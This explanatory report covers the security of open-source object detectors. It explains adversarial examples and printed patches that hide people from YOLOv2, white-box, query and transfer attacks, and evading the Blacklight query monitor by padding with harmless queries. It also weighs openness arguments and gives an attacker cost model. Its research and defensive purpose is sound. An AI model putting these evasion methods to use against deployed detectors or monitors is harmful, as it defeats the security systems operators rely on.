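# Open-source computer-vision models and the security of deployed perception systems

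## What is released when a vision model is made public

Computer vision is the field of computing that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects a picture contains and where they are. Most current systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from example images. A classifier is a network that assigns a whole image to one category. A detector finds each object in an image and gives it a box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

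Training a good detector takes a large set of labelled images and a lot of computing. Many developers publish the trained model, which anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer. Some companies use these pretrained models unchanged in their products, while others fine-tune them, meaning they train them further on their own images. The finished product, or deployed system, also includes a camera, software that prepares the frames, rules for raising an alarm, and sometimes a guard watching a screen.

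When a developer makes a vision model public, anyone can get the same files, including a shop that wants to count its customers and someone who wants to walk past the shop's camera uncounted. How much the files help the person avoiding the camera's count depends on which files the developer published and how closely the shop's system resembles the released model.

### The parts of a release

The code defines the network's structure (its architecture) and runs it. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and together with the code they make a working copy of the model. The training data are the labelled images the network learned from. The documentation covers what a user needs to run the model: the required image size, how to prepare images (preprocessing), the list of classes, the default score threshold and the known failures.

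Few releases contain all of this. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a complete release into 17 components and grades models by how many of them the developer has published under open licences. White and colleagues report that most developers release only the architecture and the final weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, based its proposed definition of open-source AI on 11 of those components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on defining openness in AI. A model that anyone can download may therefore not qualify as open source, and White and colleagues think many such models are more accurately called "open-weight".

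The architecture and weights in the usual partial release are the most useful part for an attacker, because they are enough to run the model and calculate inputs that fool it. The missing training data are a bigger loss to a researcher who wants to reproduce the model or check what went into it. A missing licence leaves a careful company unsure whether it may use a model, but it doesn't stop an attacker from downloading it. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, carried no licence.

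Some releases are more complete. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for satellite images from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. The release includes the code, a training set of 285,288 samples and weights in four sizes. Even here, the terms differ between parts. Ai2 offers the training data under CC BY 4.0, which allows almost any use with credit, but releases the weights under its own licence, with guidelines on responsible use.

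An attacker might also want a model's documentation, which is easy to overlook. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the YOLO family of detectors, has a section on limitations, which says that the model does badly on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, and on objects in unusual proportions or arrangements. Users need this information, but anyone looking for a weakness can also read it, and understanding it requires no mathematics.

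Preprocessing matters because it can change a pattern's shape before the model receives it. Software from Ultralytics, the company that publishes the YOLO26 detector, scales each image to fit within 640 pixels by default and pads the remaining space. For RT-DETR, another detector it runs, the software stretches the image to fill the whole frame. A pattern computed for YOLO26's preprocessing would reach RT-DETR slightly distorted.

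### How a detector turns an image into boxes

The 2015 version of YOLO is the simplest to follow. It resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels, passes it through the network once, and divides it into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell proposes two boxes, so the network always produces 98 boxes, even for a photograph of an empty room. Each box comes with a position, a size and a confidence, which Redmon and colleagues define as

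confidence = Pr(object) × IOU

Pr(object) is the probability that the box contains an object. IOU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. A detector in use has no true box to compare with, so the network estimates the product of Pr(object) and IOU, which is the box's confidence, directly from the image. Each cell also supplies a probability for each class, and multiplying the box's confidence by that probability gives its score for the class. A box with confidence 0.90, in a cell where "person" has probability 0.91, scores 0.82 as a person.

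Later versions propose far more boxes. YOLOv3 proposes three per grid cell at each of three scales, which comes to 6,300 boxes for a 320 × 320 image (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018).

Nearly all of the model's candidate boxes are useless, so the software discards them. It first drops every box that scores below a threshold, which is 0.25 by default in Ultralytics. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box.

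Suppose a detector draws two boxes around one person, each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with one shifted 20 pixels to the side. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their intersection over union (IOU) is 0.67. With the limit of 0.5 that Ultralytics now uses by default, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the box with the lower confidence score. An older copy of the same settings on DagsHub, a site for machine-learning projects, has a limit of 0.7, which would keep both boxes. Roboflow's *prediction parameters* describes another detection library, in which the defaults vary by model. DETR, which uses the transformer networks now common in language models, predicts its final boxes directly and doesn't need NMS, and YOLO26 has an optional mode without it. A published default is therefore only a good first guess about a deployed system, since the operator may run another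 version or may have changed the number.

Suppose the detection threshold for a camera above a door is 0.25. A person walks in and the best box around them scores 0.82, so the system draws the box and adds one to its count. Later the same person returns carrying a printed pattern that lowers the score to 0.21. This is below the threshold, so the software drops the box and lists no person for that frame. A guard watching the video would still see someone carrying an odd picture, but the counter and the alarm use only the list of boxes, so neither registers the person.

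If the operator had set the threshold at 0.15, the system would still have detected this person, but with more false alarms. The pattern also has to lower the score of every box on the person. If a neighbouring box had scored 0.74, non-maximum suppression (NMS) would have deleted it as a duplicate when the pattern was absent. If the pattern lowers only the top box's score, NMS keeps the neighbouring box, and the system reports the person at 0.74.

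Evasion means changing an object or an image so that a model misses or misreads it. The model or system under attack is the target. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "object vanishing" for attacks that make a detector miss an object. It distinguishes these from attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there, and from attacks that leave the bounding box in place but give it the wrong class.

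### Adversarial examples and what the gradient supplies

A coat over the head is evasion too, and it needs no computer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a model errs on it. The standard definition is an optimisation problem:

maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to d(x + δ, x) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it, f the model, θ its weights and y the correct answer. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The function d measures the size of the change, and ε is the maximum size allowed, for instance a few levels of brightness per pixel. The attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas a developer training the model adjusts θ to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images.

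Nguyen and colleagues reverse the sign and minimise an "adversarial loss" that the attacker chooses. The two forms are equivalent when the attacker only wants the model to be wrong, but the second makes a narrower aim easier to state. To make the model miss a person, for example, the attacker can use the scores for "there is an object in this box" as the loss.

A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels consists of 1,228,800 numbers, and almost any random change to them leaves the detector's output about the same. An attacker can find a harmful change by using the gradient, which lists, for each number, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the entire gradient in one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. The attacker then changes every number slightly in the direction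 that raises the loss, trims the result back to within ε of the original image, computes a new gradient and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

An evasion attack can change a model's answer quickly. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, a published model that answers questions about pictures. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was whether to stop or go. After four steps of the attack, the model's raw score was still higher for "stop" than for "go", at 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1.

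That experiment altered pixels in a file, which somebody standing in front of a camera can't do. They can instead use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed against a model and placed on or near an object. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it can alter only the area the patch covers. NVIDIA warns that patches from the simple procedure are brittle and would probably fail as real stickers, because lighting, shadows, camera noise and exact placement all affect them. The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern over many simulated positions and lighting conditions, so that it works on average across them. This multiplies the computation needed and still requires a gradient.

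### Full access, queries and transfer

Whether an attacker can compute that gradient depends on their access to the model. In the "white-box" setting, they have the target's code and weights, so they can compute exact gradients and test thousands of patterns on their own computers without the target's operator seeing any of it.

An attacker with query access can only submit inputs to the target model and see its outputs, like a customer of an online image-recognition service. The attacker can't compute the model's gradient directly but can estimate it by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the scores. The operator has a record of each submission and may limit their number or return labels without scores. Many cameras don't allow even query access, because a passer-by can't see the bounding boxes the model produces.

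In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model they hold, and only then uses it against a target model they don't hold. The attack succeeds to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that some overlap can be expected because many detectors share the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features before the later layers place boxes. An attacker can also compute one pattern against several surrogates together, in the hope that a pattern that fools all of them will also fool the target.

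Labels in the literature blur the distinction between attacks that query the target and attacks that work from a surrogate. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues calls both "black-box", although surrogate attacks may need no contact with the target.

A public release gives everyone full access to the released model, but this includes full access to the model inside a deployed system only if the operator runs the same weights unchanged. If the operator has fine-tuned them, the public model is a surrogate for the deployed one, close after light retraining and more distant after heavy retraining. The table below matches each part of a release to the attack step it helps with. How much that help matters depends on what else the attack requires, such as printing and on-site testing.

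| Released part | Step of an attack that it makes easier | What the attacker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Building a copy of the network, or training a surrogate with the same architecture | The learned weights |
| Weights (with code) | Computing exact gradients and testing patterns offline, without limit | Whether the deployed system runs these weights or a fine-tuned version |
| Training data | Training a surrogate that errs as the target does; checking a pattern on realistic scenes | What private images the operator added |
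| Input size and preprocessing | Computing a pattern that survives resizing; hiding a picture that appears only after resizing (an image-scaling attack) | The camera, its distance and its compression |
| Class list | Choosing which score to lower, or which wrong class to aim for | Which classes trigger an action |
| Default threshold and overlap limit | Judging how far a score has to fall | The operator's actual settings |
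| Known failures | Finding a weakness without any calculation | Whether later training removed it |

The weights are harder for an attacker to replace than the items in the other rows. An attacker can often find an input size or a threshold by experiment, or do without it. Computing a model's exact gradient requires its weights, so an attacker who lacks them must estimate the gradient through queries or use the gradient of a surrogate model instead.

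### Open detectors from YOLO to the present

Before YOLO, accurate detection was slow. R-CNN, a leading method of the time, proposed about 2,000 regions per image and classified each one, which took more than 40 seconds. YOLO processed each image in one pass through the network and handled 45 images a second on a single graphics card. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes it as the first real-time detector to do all of the detection in one network. Redmon and colleagues published their training and testing code and pretrained models online, so others could use the detector on live video immediately.

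Facebook's AI research group followed with Detectron in 2018 and its successor, Detectron2, in 2019. These are code libraries that include a range of detectors, with a catalogue of downloadable weights for each. They were designed for accuracy and suited researchers who wanted to compare designs. YOLO remained popular where speed mattered. In issue 201 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2020) attributes its popularity with developers to its being fast, well documented and open source, and recounts how the name passed between several owners.

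Publication also leaves a developer with little say over what others do with a model, as Joseph Redmon, YOLO's creator, found. Redmon and Farhadi end the YOLOv3 paper by asking what people will do with detectors now that they have them. They name the harvesting of personal data and military killing, and disclose funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research in a footnote. On 20 February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped doing vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He was responding to an argument over a new rule at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, requiring authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. One reply, recorded in Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), was that he could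 have done more good by staying and using his standing to raise awareness. His departure did not withdraw existing copies of YOLO or stop its development. Two months later other developers released YOLOv4, as Synced reported in *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020). Redmon has since returned to the field and now works at Ai2 on machine learning for the environment, where he is a lead author on OlmoEarth.

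Several groups have kept releasing new versions. Ultralytics's catalogue includes YOLOv7, v8, v9, v10 and YOLO11, and the company's current documentation covers YOLO26 and previews YOLO27. In 2023 Meta released Segment Anything, which traces the outline of whatever object a user points to. It doesn't name the object, so it isn't strictly a detector. Meta published the code and weights along with a training set of more than a billion outlines.

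Using one of these models now takes very little skill. Three lines of Python load a pretrained detector and run it on a picture. Ultralytics' software reads directly from webcams and network cameras, and the model file includes the class names. The company lists detecting spare parts in a factory, tracking football players and detecting falls as typical uses. Someone testing how a printed pattern changes the score for "person" can start from the same three lines of code.

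## Arguments about openness and what access is worth to an attacker

Long before anyone published a vision model, people argued about whether publishing the design of a cipher, a lock or a piece of software makes it less safe. Most security engineers came to distrust secrecy. Their reasons are good but depend on features of ciphers and software that trained networks only partly share.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

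In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for designing military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as requiring that the system not depend on secrecy and that an enemy be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and under the third rule users must be able to change it easily. Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

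If an enemy captures a cipher machine, the army can issue new keys if only the key was secret, but it has to replace every machine it owns if the security depended on a secret design. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, Schneier (2002) generalises this to other systems, arguing that a system is more fragile the more secrets it needs, because losing any one of them may break it.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a design to remain secure if it is published, but it does not require publication. The argument for publishing is that outsiders find flaws. In every case Schneier could think of, outside experts found flaws in a cipher developed in secret once it became public. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, add that hiding a flaw makes repair less likely.

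Schneier thinks publishing a design is worthwhile only if a community of people is able and willing to examine it, and if others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from the mistakes. He would keep missile guidance algorithms secret because they fail the second condition, since few friendly builders would benefit and enemies would. Detectors meet both conditions fairly well, because many researchers study how vision models fail and many companies build products from the same few models.

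The principle is harder to apply to a detector, because a detector has no key. The weights are the nearest equivalent, but a poor one. A computer can generate a new cipher key in an instant, but new weights require another training run, and the new network may repeat many of the old one's mistakes if it learned from the same pictures. A company that sells cameras with the model inside also gives every customer a copy of the weights, which a determined customer may be able to extract.

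An essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that secrecy provides some security because it increases the work an attacker must do, but warns that security which depends mainly on a secret is brittle. Keeping a model's weights private can likewise be worthwhile because it slows an attacker down, but only until someone leaks them.

How long a secret lasts depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the trespasser's friends will walk around it. Attackers can probe most software repeatedly and tell each other what they find, so traps in it don't stay hidden. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without learning where it is or what it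 recorded. Swire concludes that improved security alone probably doesn't justify openness about surveillance.

An attacker learns very little by walking past a shop's camera with a printed pattern. With a copy of the camera's detector, they can film themselves at home and see every bounding box it draws.

In a 2004 article, Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the open-source argument assumes that disclosure helps attackers little and defenders a lot, and the military argument assumes the reverse. A published detector helps both attackers and defenders, so neither argument settles whether publishing it improves security.

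### Flaws without a patch

Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders because they can usually fix it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this is why disclosure works well in computer security, and that AI researchers can't assume the same conditions hold elsewhere. The paper followed OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, when people on both sides of the dispute over that decision were borrowing arguments from software security.

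Their framework assesses what attackers and defenders would each gain from a publication, beyond what they would otherwise have had. For attackers, the gain depends on whether they could have found the knowledge themselves and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to distribute to everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of a failed fix involves mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with the key to one office could derive the master key for the whole building. He wrote that there was no simple or complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Unlike software, a lock can't be fixed with a download. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but according to *Internet Shield* (2003), they had known about the weakness for more than a century without telling the public. That somewhat weakens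 their complaint, since a burglar could have learned the trick from the trade while the tenants knew nothing about it.

Even in software, disclosure has drawbacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks stayed the same. Defenders who can patch quickly may accept these drawbacks, but disclosure looks less worthwhile if the patch takes years or never comes.

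Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly worried about people using AI to attack society, for instance by faking a chief executive's voice on the phone. An attack on a detector instead targets the AI system itself, which is digital, and they consider digital systems the easiest kind to patch at scale. A vendor can send new weights to a connected camera as easily as any other update, but it doesn't have a set of weights without the flaw.

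Adversarial training, the usual remedy, trains a model on attacked pictures as well as unaltered ones, but it only partly protects the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. A classifier trained in the ordinary way labelled 93.07% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 2.25% after a full-access attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 51.59% but lowered it on unaltered pictures to 82.60%.

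The closest equivalent to a patch lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than ten points and still left the model wrong on nearly half of the attacked ones. A shop that used such a model to count customers would get less accurate counts every day, though it might never be attacked. Results for a full-size detector would differ, but its owner would also have to choose between everyday accuracy and resistance to attack.

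In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) apply the argument to published models, which an attacker can use to prepare an attack on products that contain them. They write that every attack they review is also possible to some extent without full access, but inherently more difficult. They don't measure how much more difficult, which anyone deciding whether to release a model would want to know.

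Hintersdorf and colleagues nevertheless favour openness. Outsiders can audit a published model, test new attacks and defences on it, and adapt it to their own needs with less data. They "firmly believe" that these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for large language models and image generators. They are considering innovation and research as well as security, and their conclusion applies only loosely to a detector in an alarm system. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out these wider benefits. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, but they accept that a publication which harms security may still be worthwhile, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

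### Should a test assume full access?

Many researchers who test a defence assume that the attacker has full access to the model, knows the defence and has unlimited computing power. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to machine learning, and the field adopted it after earlier defences failed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that most of the defences proposed up to then had only made the gradient hard to compute, and that an attacker could easily get around this. Eykholt and colleagues quote them as writing that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

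Eykholt and colleagues think this standard has done harm because, under it, models are assessed in isolation, when a real system also has passwords, logs, usage limits and people who respond to alarms. A defence must be almost perfect to be accepted, while researchers can base an attack on access that no outsider would have. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

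Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model's weights and knows at least 30% of the week's record requests, or about 24,700. They point out that a physician sees about 20 patients a day, or 140 a week. An employee with enough privileges to get the weights and the logs could probably bypass the detector altogether. Eykholt and colleagues make a similar complaint about a well-known 2018 attack on road-sign classifiers, although two of them, Eykholt and Rahmati, co-authored that work.

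They then tested what an operator could do by monitoring queries. Each trial began with a picture that the CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled correctly, and the attack succeeded if it made the classifier give a wrong label. With no monitoring, the full-access and query-only attacks both succeeded in all 100 trials. Against the ordinary model, the full-access attack needed about 7 queries on average and the query-only attack about 63.

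Successive queries in an attack are nearly identical, which makes them easy to spot. Eykholt and colleagues added Blacklight, a monitor that computes a short code from each query and raises an alarm when the code matches that of a recent query. With both Blacklight and adversarial training in place, the full-access attack succeeded before detection in only 7 of 100 trials, and the query-only attack in 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, even though many of them might be expected to look alike.

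An attacker can hide from a query monitor by mixing in harmless queries. The monitor Blacklight kept only the last 50 queries, and Eykholt and colleagues report success rates close to 100% for attackers who put enough harmless queries between their own. Those attackers had to send many extra queries, though, and guess how many the monitor kept.

All this depends on the attacker sending queries to the operator. The full-access half of the experiment is therefore odd, since someone who has the weights can compute the gradient on their own computer, where Blacklight has no queries to inspect. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a substitute model from harmless queries and attack it offline, but they leave that problem open. An attacker doesn't need those queries if the developer has published the model.

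Their criticism is therefore strongest for systems with private models and no public way to submit queries, such as the hospital's. If a product runs a published model unchanged, the attacker does have full access to the model. Products fine-tuned from a public model fall in between. For these, a tester might assume that the attacker has every public model but not the product's own weights, as the defence PubDef does. Full access remains a sensible assumption for judging the model itself, but it is much less useful for estimating how often anyone will beat the whole system.

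### A simple cost model

A simple model makes the value of access easier to see. Suppose an attacker wants to get past a camera and can try more than once. The attacker spends a fixed amount F on developing the attack and c on each trial. Each trial succeeds with probability p. After a failed trial, the attacker is caught with probability d and otherwise tries again.

Let P be the chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone catches them. The first trial works with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails and nobody notices, which puts the attacker back at the start. So

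P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

If d is 0.1, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding before the attacker is caught, and one that works 50% of the time has a 91% chance. The table gives results for other values, all of them illustrative.

| Chance that a trial works (p) | Failures rarely noticed (d = 0.01) | Failures sometimes noticed (d = 0.1) | Failures often noticed (d = 0.5) |
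|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 71% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 67% |

When nobody notices failures, even a bad attack usually succeeds eventually, so improving it helps little. Improving it matters much more when failures have consequences. In the right-hand column, raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the attacker about seven times as likely to succeed.

Costs can be added in the same way. The attempts end after 1/(p + d − pd) trials on average, which for d = 0.1 is about 6.9 trials with the weak attack and 1.8 with the strong one. If V is the value of success and L the loss from getting caught, the attacker's expected gain is

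PV − (1 − P)L − c/(p + d − pd) − F

Suppose success is worth £1,000, getting caught costs £1,000 and each trial costs £20. Before development costs, the weak attack loses about £450 on average and the strong one gains about £780. An attacker who cares only about money should give up on the weak attack, and should develop the strong one if development costs less than about £780.

A public copy of the detector lowers the cost of development, because the attacker no longer has to collect pictures and train a substitute. It also lets them run trials offline, where each one uses a little electricity and no guard or monitor can see a failure, so c is close to zero and d is exactly zero. The attacker can discard thousands of bad patterns at home and take only the best one to the site, which raises p for the trials that carry a risk.

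The copy does not change the cost of printing the pattern and travelling to the site, or the chance that the guard notices someone behaving strangely. The rise in p also depends on how well success at home predicts success at the site. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, or the light is poor, a pattern that worked on every home video may fail there.

The value of d depends on what the operator does with a detection. When an evasion attempt fails at a camera that counts customers, the system counts one more customer and nobody notices. At a fence where each detection sounds an alarm, the attacker may not get another try after the first failure. The attacker can keep trying at the counting camera but gets no sign of whether a pattern worked, so they may not know when to stop or which pattern to keep.

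The formula assumes that trials are independent, and real trials rarely are. Suppose a pattern either fools a particular camera every time or never fools it, with equal probability. Then p is 0.5 for the first trial, but an attacker who fails once with that pattern will keep failing. The chance of eventual success is therefore 50% rather than 91%. An attacker who can see why a trial failed may do better than the formula predicts, because they can change the pattern before the next one. The model helps show which quantities matter, but it shouldn't be used to predict a break-in.

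### What a release adds to the alternatives

A published model helps an attacker only as far as it improves on their other options. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the question of whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway. For a vision model, the main alternatives to the published copy are querying the target, extracting a copy of it and using a similar model.

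In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the query-only attack needed only about 63 queries against the ordinary model, though that was between nine and ten times as many as the full-access attack needed. Full access would therefore have saved the attacker almost nothing against an online service that charges very little per picture and doesn't monitor its customers. It would save more if the service watched for near-identical pictures. An attacker can't use the query-only method against a shop's camera that gives passers-by no output.

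An attacker can extract a model by submitting many ordinary pictures, recording the model's answers and training a new network to reproduce them. A monitor that looks for near-identical queries would not flag these pictures. The attacker still needs query access and has to pay for the training, and the resulting copy is imperfect. If the target uses the weights of a published model, the attacker can get an exact copy without this work.

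An attacker can develop an attack on a similar public model as easily as on the model the target uses. A developer about to release another detector can therefore fairly say that attackers already have plenty to practise on. The strength of this argument depends on how often attacks built on one detector work on others, which researchers have measured in the laboratory and on commercial products. A new release helps attackers little if attacks transfer well, because existing models would do. If attacks transfer badly, the exact weights are more useful to an attacker, and publishing them exposes mainly the products that run them.

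Shevlane and Dafoe reject one form of the developer's argument, that a research group's publication makes no difference because a rival will soon publish anyway. The rival can reason the same way, so Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. This is reasonable advice for a kind of model that nobody has released yet. It has less force for another general-purpose detector, because thousands of people already have copies of earlier ones and the field cannot recall them.

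How much defenders gain from publication also depends on the access they already have. A vendor that trained its own detector has full access to it and can run any attack on it, so publishing the model gives its engineers nothing new to test, though they may learn something from outsiders who examine it. People who would otherwise have no access gain more, such as a company deciding whether to buy a product built on the model, or a university group with an idea for a defence.

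Attackers also differ in how much they gain. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people who have the skill to use a piece of knowledge but not to produce it, and they think published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. A release matters less to a government agency, which could train its own detector to practise on, or to a shoplifter who pulls down a hat and looks at the floor, who doesn't need a detector. It matters most to someone who can run a few lines of Python and follow a published method but couldn't have assembled the training data.

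## Experiments in which the attacker holds the detector itself

A public copy of a detector helps an attacker only if they can use it to compute patterns that fool the target. Researchers test this by attacking a detector whose code and weights they have, so their experiments give a good idea of the most a release can help an attacker. In some experiments, they also repeated the attack without the weights, and the difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much the weights help.

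### Hiding a person from YOLOv2

The first physical attacks on detectors altered stop signs, which nearly all look alike. People are harder to hide because they differ in build, clothing and pose, so a pattern that hides one person may not hide the next. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed a pattern to hide people from YOLOv2. The pattern goes on a cardboard square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body.

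Their program starts from random colours. It pastes the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to change the pattern so that a loss goes down. The loss has three terms:

L = L_obj + αL_nps + βL_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. Objectness is YOLOv2's estimate of the probability that a box contains an object of any kind. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckled patterns score higher than smooth ones. Thys and colleagues set the multipliers α and β by trial.

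The printability and smoothness terms are included because the pattern has to work when printed and filmed. A program that optimised the pattern using only the objectness term could rely on colours that printers can't reproduce or details too small for a camera to capture. If the 40 cm square is 40 pixels wide in a video frame, each pixel covers a centimetre of cardboard, and the camera averages out any finer detail.

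People also tilt the cardboard, walk closer and step into shadow. The program therefore turned the pattern by up to 20 degrees in either direction, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise before each run of the detector. This is the usual remedy for brittle patches, which Nguyen and colleagues call expectation over transformation and write as an average loss:

minimise over δ: E[L(t(x + δ))], averaged over random transformations t

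Suppose pattern A lowers a person's score to 0.05 when held straight, but only to 0.70 when tilted ten degrees to the left or right. Pattern B lowers it to 0.30 in all three positions. An attacker who tested only the straight position would choose A. Over the three positions, the person's score averages 0.48 with A and 0.30 with B, so the program chooses B. With a threshold of 0.4, B hides the person in all three positions, while A works only when held straight.

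Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the loss on test photographs and compared them with a square of random noise:

| Pattern pasted on each person | Share of people still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower objectness × "person" score | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because Thys and colleagues counted whatever YOLOv2 found in the unaltered photographs as correct. The other rows give the share of those detections that YOLOv2 still made at a threshold of 0.4. Covering part of the body with noise lowered that share by about 13 points, and the best computed pattern lowered it by another 61.

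Lowering the class score worked less well. One pattern made this way came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. YOLOv2's training data includes a "teddy bear" class, so Thys and colleagues expected such a pattern to do worse against a detector trained without that class.

All these figures come from patterns pasted into image files. Thys and colleagues also printed their pattern and filmed people holding it, but they judged the result by eye and gave no count. They thought it worked quite well when held in the right place. The pattern transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, so an attacker who guessed wrong about which detector the target used would have lost much of its effect.

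Thys and colleagues also pointed out that the method needs no labelled pictures, since the detector itself produces the bounding boxes. An attacker with the weights and some footage of a particular entrance could compute a pattern for that entrance. They presumed it would work better than a general one, but did not test this.

### The same target with and without its weights

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tried both white-box and black-box attacks on a classifier that another group had published. The classifier separates photographs from computer-generated images, which might help a social network find fake profile pictures.

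They measured its performance by AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of fakes the classifier catches against the share of real photographs it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real photograph. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the classifier almost always gives the fake the lower score.

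Without an attack, the classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on images from almost all the generators tested. With full access, Carlini and Farid could reduce the AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixels by the smallest step that an image file can store. At that AUC, a fake would score higher than a photograph in about five of every 10,000 pairs. Changing only 1% of the pixels was enough for half of the fakes to pass as real, and 4% was enough for 89.7%. Each attack took less than a tenth of a second. A single visible patch, covering 1% of the picture and reusable on any fake, reduced the AUC to 0.085.

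To attack the detector without access to its weights, the researchers trained their own smaller classifier on about a million generated images and the corresponding photographs. This classifier was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.85. They altered images to fool it and then showed the same images to the target, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. The attack almost never failed when the researchers had the weights, but even without them it made the target perform much worse than chance.

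The second attacker knew quite a lot about the target, however. Carlini and Farid trained their substitute for the same task, on images from the same generator that the target's developers had used. They also looked for the smallest change that would fool the substitute, which leaves little margin for differences between the two models. A larger change might have transferred better.

The results may not carry over to detectors of people or cars. Carlini and Farid found that they could fool the generated-face detector with changes about ten times smaller than those needed against an ordinary image classifier. Telling generated faces from photographed ones depends on faint traces in the pixels, which are easy to disturb.

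They also point out that a forger may not need an adversarial example. If a classifier catches 90% of fakes, a forger who doesn't care which face ends up on the profile can upload different fakes until one gets through, which will take ten attempts on average. Computing an adversarial example is worthwhile when the forger needs one particular picture to pass or can't risk nine rejections.

### Detectors that rebuild the image

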